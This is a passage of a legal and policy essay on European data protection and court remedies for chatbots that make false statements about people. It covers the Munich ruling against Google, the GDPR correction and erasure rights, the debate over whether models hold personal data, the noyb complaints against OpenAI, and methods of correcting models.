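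Google argued that it was only summarising other people's websites. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It treated the summary as Google's own statement and denied Google the protection that search engines have for ordinary results. Otherwise the publisher might have had nobody to hold responsible. The court applied a German rule under which someone seeking an order to stop a statement does not have to prove fault. That removes the obstacle Schaake would have faced in the United States, but such an order does not bring compensation.

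Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher is still responsible for a false statement that readers could check, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading headline. It added that the summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The German court's reasoning about warnings is better than the Georgia court's, at least for products that companies offer as a quick way to find facts. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

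The Munich court could not apply the GDPR because the claimants were companies. Schaake, as an individual, would not have had that problem. Tim Turner, a British data protection expert, told the Daily Dot in 2022 that the false claim about her was enough for a complaint that Meta was processing unfair and inaccurate data.

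## Complaints under European data protection law: accuracy, correction and erasure

In Heikkilä's 2022 article, officials at CNIL, the French data protection regulator, said that information is not free to reuse just because it is public. The precedent was CNIL's action against Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from public web pages so that its customers, mainly police forces, can identify people.

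In December 2021, CNIL ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in France. CNIL emphasised that companies need a legal basis for processing even public data, according to *French and British Data Authority's Latest Actions Are Unjust* (2021) by ITIF, an American technology think tank that opposed the order. CNIL then fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022. Its *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022* (2022) describes how the company took faces, including children's, from social networks, blogs and employers' websites. CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million in May 2023, according to Dissent's *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (2023). It is unclear whether Clearview ever paid, according to a report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*.

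So CNIL's statement was right, but it settles less about language models than it may seem to, because consent is only one of the legal bases in the GDPR. Another is legitimate interest, which a company can rely on if its reasons for using the data outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Kuru (2024) notes that the debate about training ChatGPT on public data has centred on this basis. CNIL now considers it the most likely basis for AI developers, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest as a legal basis*. CNIL still holds that posting something publicly is not consent, as BCLP's *Web scraping for AI training in France* explains, but a developer who meets its conditions may not need consent.

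Heikkilä returned to the subject in April 2023 with "OpenAI's hunger for data is coming back to bite it". Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, and regulators elsewhere, including Canada's, were investigating. A CNIL expert told her that regulators could ban the service, fine OpenAI or make it delete models and data. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, expected the dispute to reach the EU's highest court and take years.

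The Canadian investigation ended in a finding against OpenAI, while European regulators have made much less progress. ITIF's *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026) reports that the Canadian regulators accepted the purpose of ChatGPT but called OpenAI's use of public data "overbroad", since people would not have expected it and had not consented.

### What a person can demand

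Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the applicant can ask the company that runs the chatbot what data it holds about her and where it came from. Article 16 entitles her to a correction, and Article 17 to deletion in certain cases, such as when the company processed the data unlawfully.

She can also object under Article 21 if the company relies on legitimate interest. The company must then stop processing her data unless it has "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, a test Barczentewicz quotes in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*.

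The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or delete what is wrong, even if Heikkilä never complains. In May 2024 a taskforce of European regulators concluded that OpenAI's warnings about errors were useful but did not satisfy this principle, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

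According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce also noted that OpenAI suggests deletion when it cannot make a correction. Deletion is a poor substitute for correction when someone wants the right information shown. Article 17 also has exceptions that Article 16 does not, including one for freedom of expression.

OpenAI now has a form for such requests, described in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People must prove their identity, link to the chats in question and explain what is wrong. OpenAI weighs their privacy against the public interest and may refuse. It says it cannot investigate disputed facts, so a person whom ChatGPT accuses of an invented crime has to supply evidence that the accusation is false. If the request succeeds, the information stops appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI does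 not promise to remove it from the model.

### Whether a model contains personal data

That last limitation matters only if the model contains personal data to remove, and HmbBfDI, the data protection regulator of the German city-state of Hamburg, argued in July 2024 that it does not. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). A model processes this sentence as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that represent how such fragments relate to one another, and the regulator sees no information about a particular Mia Müller in those numbers. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a person or to something that belongs to one.

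The Hamburg regulator knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but it doubted that this changed the legal position, because EU law only counts ways of identifying people that are legal and do not take disproportionate effort. Nasr and colleagues had put the cost of one attack at about $200. The regulator replied that this paid for 25 million queries but not for the expertise, or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

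Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reject the argument. (Edwards is the professor Heikkilä had quoted.) They point out that GPT-4 handles "Müller" as one token. Their better objection is that a model represents the same token differently depending on the words around it, so "Müller" after "Thomas" can refer to the footballer. It also makes no difference that people cannot read the numbers, since they cannot read the ones and zeros on a hard disk either.

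The Hamburg paper responds to a similar comparison, between models and encrypted text, by arguing that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training data. This is true, but a model that does not retain most of its training data can still contain one person's phone number.

Binns and Edwards concede that the Hamburg argument may work for people with no presence online. If a model's training data contains nothing about a Mia Müller, and it generates a sentence calling her a liar because of how it links "Mia" and "Müller" with other words, they might agree that the sentence is not about anyone. The measurements of GPT-4o support a similar division, since it could give most famous people's birthdays but had very little information about ordinary people.

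The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB (2024) wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and that regulators should judge each one separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of getting such data through ordinary queries are both insignificant, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The EDPB (2025) called this bar "high" in a presentation.

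This test is better than Hamburg's because it depends on what a model can reveal rather than what its fragments look like, but it is vague. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" and predicts that regulators will reach different conclusions. The law firm VISCHER had proposed a more specific test in *Language models with and without personal data*, under which a model holds personal data only if users of a given application are likely to enter a prompt that brings it out. On that view, the same model could hold personal data in a public chatbot and none in a tool that only sorts invoices.

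Both sides agree that people have rights over a chatbot's answers. According to the Hamburg paper, someone who gets false information about themselves from a chatbot can demand access, correction and, where applicable, deletion from whoever runs it. In the paper's view, these demands don't apply to the model itself, so a reliable filter would be enough, and a developer's unlawful training of a model makes no legal difference to a company that uses it.

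If the model contains personal data, a filter may not be enough. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that even a small amount of memorised personal data normally brings a model under data protection law, and that people may then be able to demand that their data be deleted from the model itself. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, regulators can respond to unlawful training with measures such as fines and orders to erase data or retrain the model.

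### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first with the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure.

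Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or delete the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. It added that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research", according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). Schrems also complained that OpenAI had not told him what data it held about him or where the date came from.

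Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* argued that noyb was going too far. A wrong birthday is a small harm, but it is a good test case because nobody can dispute the correct date and there is no public interest in the wrong one. If OpenAI cannot correct a birthday, it is unlikely to be able to correct a disputed account of someone's career.

The second complaint concerned a much more serious falsehood. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025 and asked it to fine OpenAI and order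 the company to delete the output and adjust the model. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.

OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added web search, which improves accuracy. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledged that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that these could have influenced the answer. ChatGPT had given him several different stories, all wrong.

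The Decoder tried to reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT and four other chatbots and failed. This is weak evidence about the version Holmen used, especially as ChatGPT had changed since. noyb published only a screenshot of the answer, which leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation, so the correct family details could have come from something Holmen had typed earlier or from the training data, or they could have been lucky guesses. noyb told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that the answer had also appeared in other accounts, but it shared no evidence from those accounts. It had searched newspaper archives and found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder.

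The accusation is inaccurate regardless. The accuracy principle covers what a company produces about a person, whatever the source, and OpenAI could check the conversation in its own records. The missing history matters more for the remedy, because if the family details came from the chat, there may have been nothing about Holmen in the model to delete. noyb says the false story may still be in OpenAI's data, partly because the company uses conversations for training by default. That is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

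Both complaints ended up in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment, because the GDPR gives that country's regulator the lead in cross-border cases. Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that it could not handle Schrems's case alone, and the Irish regulator passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. Nineteen months after the filing, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending. Holmen's case was also pending ten months after noyb filed it. The last entry in noyb's log of that case is an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025.

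### Ways to correct a model

Companies have several ways to stop a false or unwanted statement about someone, and most of them leave the model as it was.

| Method | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | Which prompts or answers get through | The model, and answers that identify the person in other words |
| Searching the web | The text the model works from | The model, and errors on the pages it finds |
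| Further training | How the model tends to answer | Information the model no longer volunteers |
| Editing a fact | The numbers behind a particular statement | Related errors, and possible damage elsewhere |
| Removing data and retraining | The whole model | Guesses from a name, and hallucination |
| Unlearning | The model, as an approximation of retraining | Traces of the data, and weaker performance |

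Blocking is quick, and OpenAI has used it. When the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, he asked OpenAI to erase his data. Binns and Edwards report that OpenAI apparently responded by filtering his name. Hanff then demanded that it delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, apparently without success. A filter can miss a misspelled name or a description such as "the mayor of" a certain town. It can also block too much. A filter on Heikkilä's name would stop answers about every other Melissa Heikkilä, and one on Schrems's name would block information about his work along with the wrong birthday.

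Web search probably helped Holmen most. noyb says ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began looking people up online. A model is less likely to make something up about a person when it can draw on pages about them. But BlenderBot 3 and Google's AI Overview could search too, and both still produced false accusations. Search also does little for people who have nothing written about them online, and the underlying model could repeat the error about Holmen if used without search.

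noyb asked for further training in Holmen's case. Developers can train a model to say less about private individuals, or to admit that it does not know them. The drawback, according to Binns and Edwards, is that a model trained to avoid personal information becomes less useful for the many tasks that need it. Teaching it to decline only when it lacks the facts would be better, and some models in Chen and colleagues' test already refused most such questions.

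The closest thing to correcting a wrong birthday is editing the model itself. Binns and Edwards describe work by Meng and colleagues, who located the parts of a GPT model that produce a statement such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and changed them. The model still gave the new answer when people reworded the question. A later method could insert tens of thousands of facts, though it risked making the model's other answers worse. Editing suits Schrems's case better than Holmen's because a birthday has one correct value. ChatGPT had told Holmen several different stories, so there may have been no stable false "fact" to change.

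Retraining without a person's data is the most thorough way to remove memorised facts, and the most expensive. One way to reduce the cost is to split the training data into parts and train a separate component on each, so that a deletion affects only one of them. With 20 equal parts, a request about a single page means retraining 5% of the system. But if *k* requests each concern a page in a random part, the expected share to retrain is

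1 − (1 − 1/20)^*k*.

Fifty requests would affect about 92% of the parts. Handling them in one batch would take slightly less computation than training the whole system once, while handling them one at a time would take two and a half times as much as training it once. A single request from someone who appears on many pages would affect most of the parts.

Unlearning aims for a similar result by adjusting the finished model. It is cheaper, but it makes the model worse at other things, and researchers mostly test whether it removes a document rather than information about a person. Binns and Edwards suggest that it may work best for people who appear in only a few of a model's sources. They doubt that it can yet handle large numbers of requests, and note that Google dealt with around three million requests to remove search results in five years. OpenAI could face similar numbers if even a small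 share of the 72% who told Staufer and Morehouse that they would want erasure or correction made a request.

Binns and Edwards therefore propose matching the remedy to the harm, which seems sensible. Blocking and search can within days stop a model from repeating a story about an invented murder. A memorised private phone number justifies more expensive work, because anyone who gets around the filter can still obtain it.

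### The Italian fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to act and took the strongest measures. It blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, partly because the chatbot made inaccurate statements about people, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes. On 20 December 2024, the Garante published a decision fining OpenAI €15 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

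The fine was mainly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, telling people too little about it, failing to report a data breach in March 2023 and having no age checks. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) does not list false statements about people among the violations, although they had helped to prompt the original ban. The fine would therefore not have established what OpenAI owes someone like Holmen, even if the court had upheld it.

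On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations. The court held that a pending case has to move to the new lead regulator whatever the type of violation, and noted that other national regulators had already sent their files to Ireland. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court ruled only on the one about the Garante's power to decide the case.

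The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. When the ruling came out, the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). No other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by then, although Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023. The Polish case began with a complaint about false biographical details.

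Regulators have achieved more through pressure without fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. These measures affect what companies collect and what they tell people, but do little for someone a chatbot has already said something false about.

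The rules may also change before Ireland decides. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open. The amendment would strengthen OpenAI's position on the legal basis for training, the central question in the Italian case, but it would not resolve complaints about false answers.
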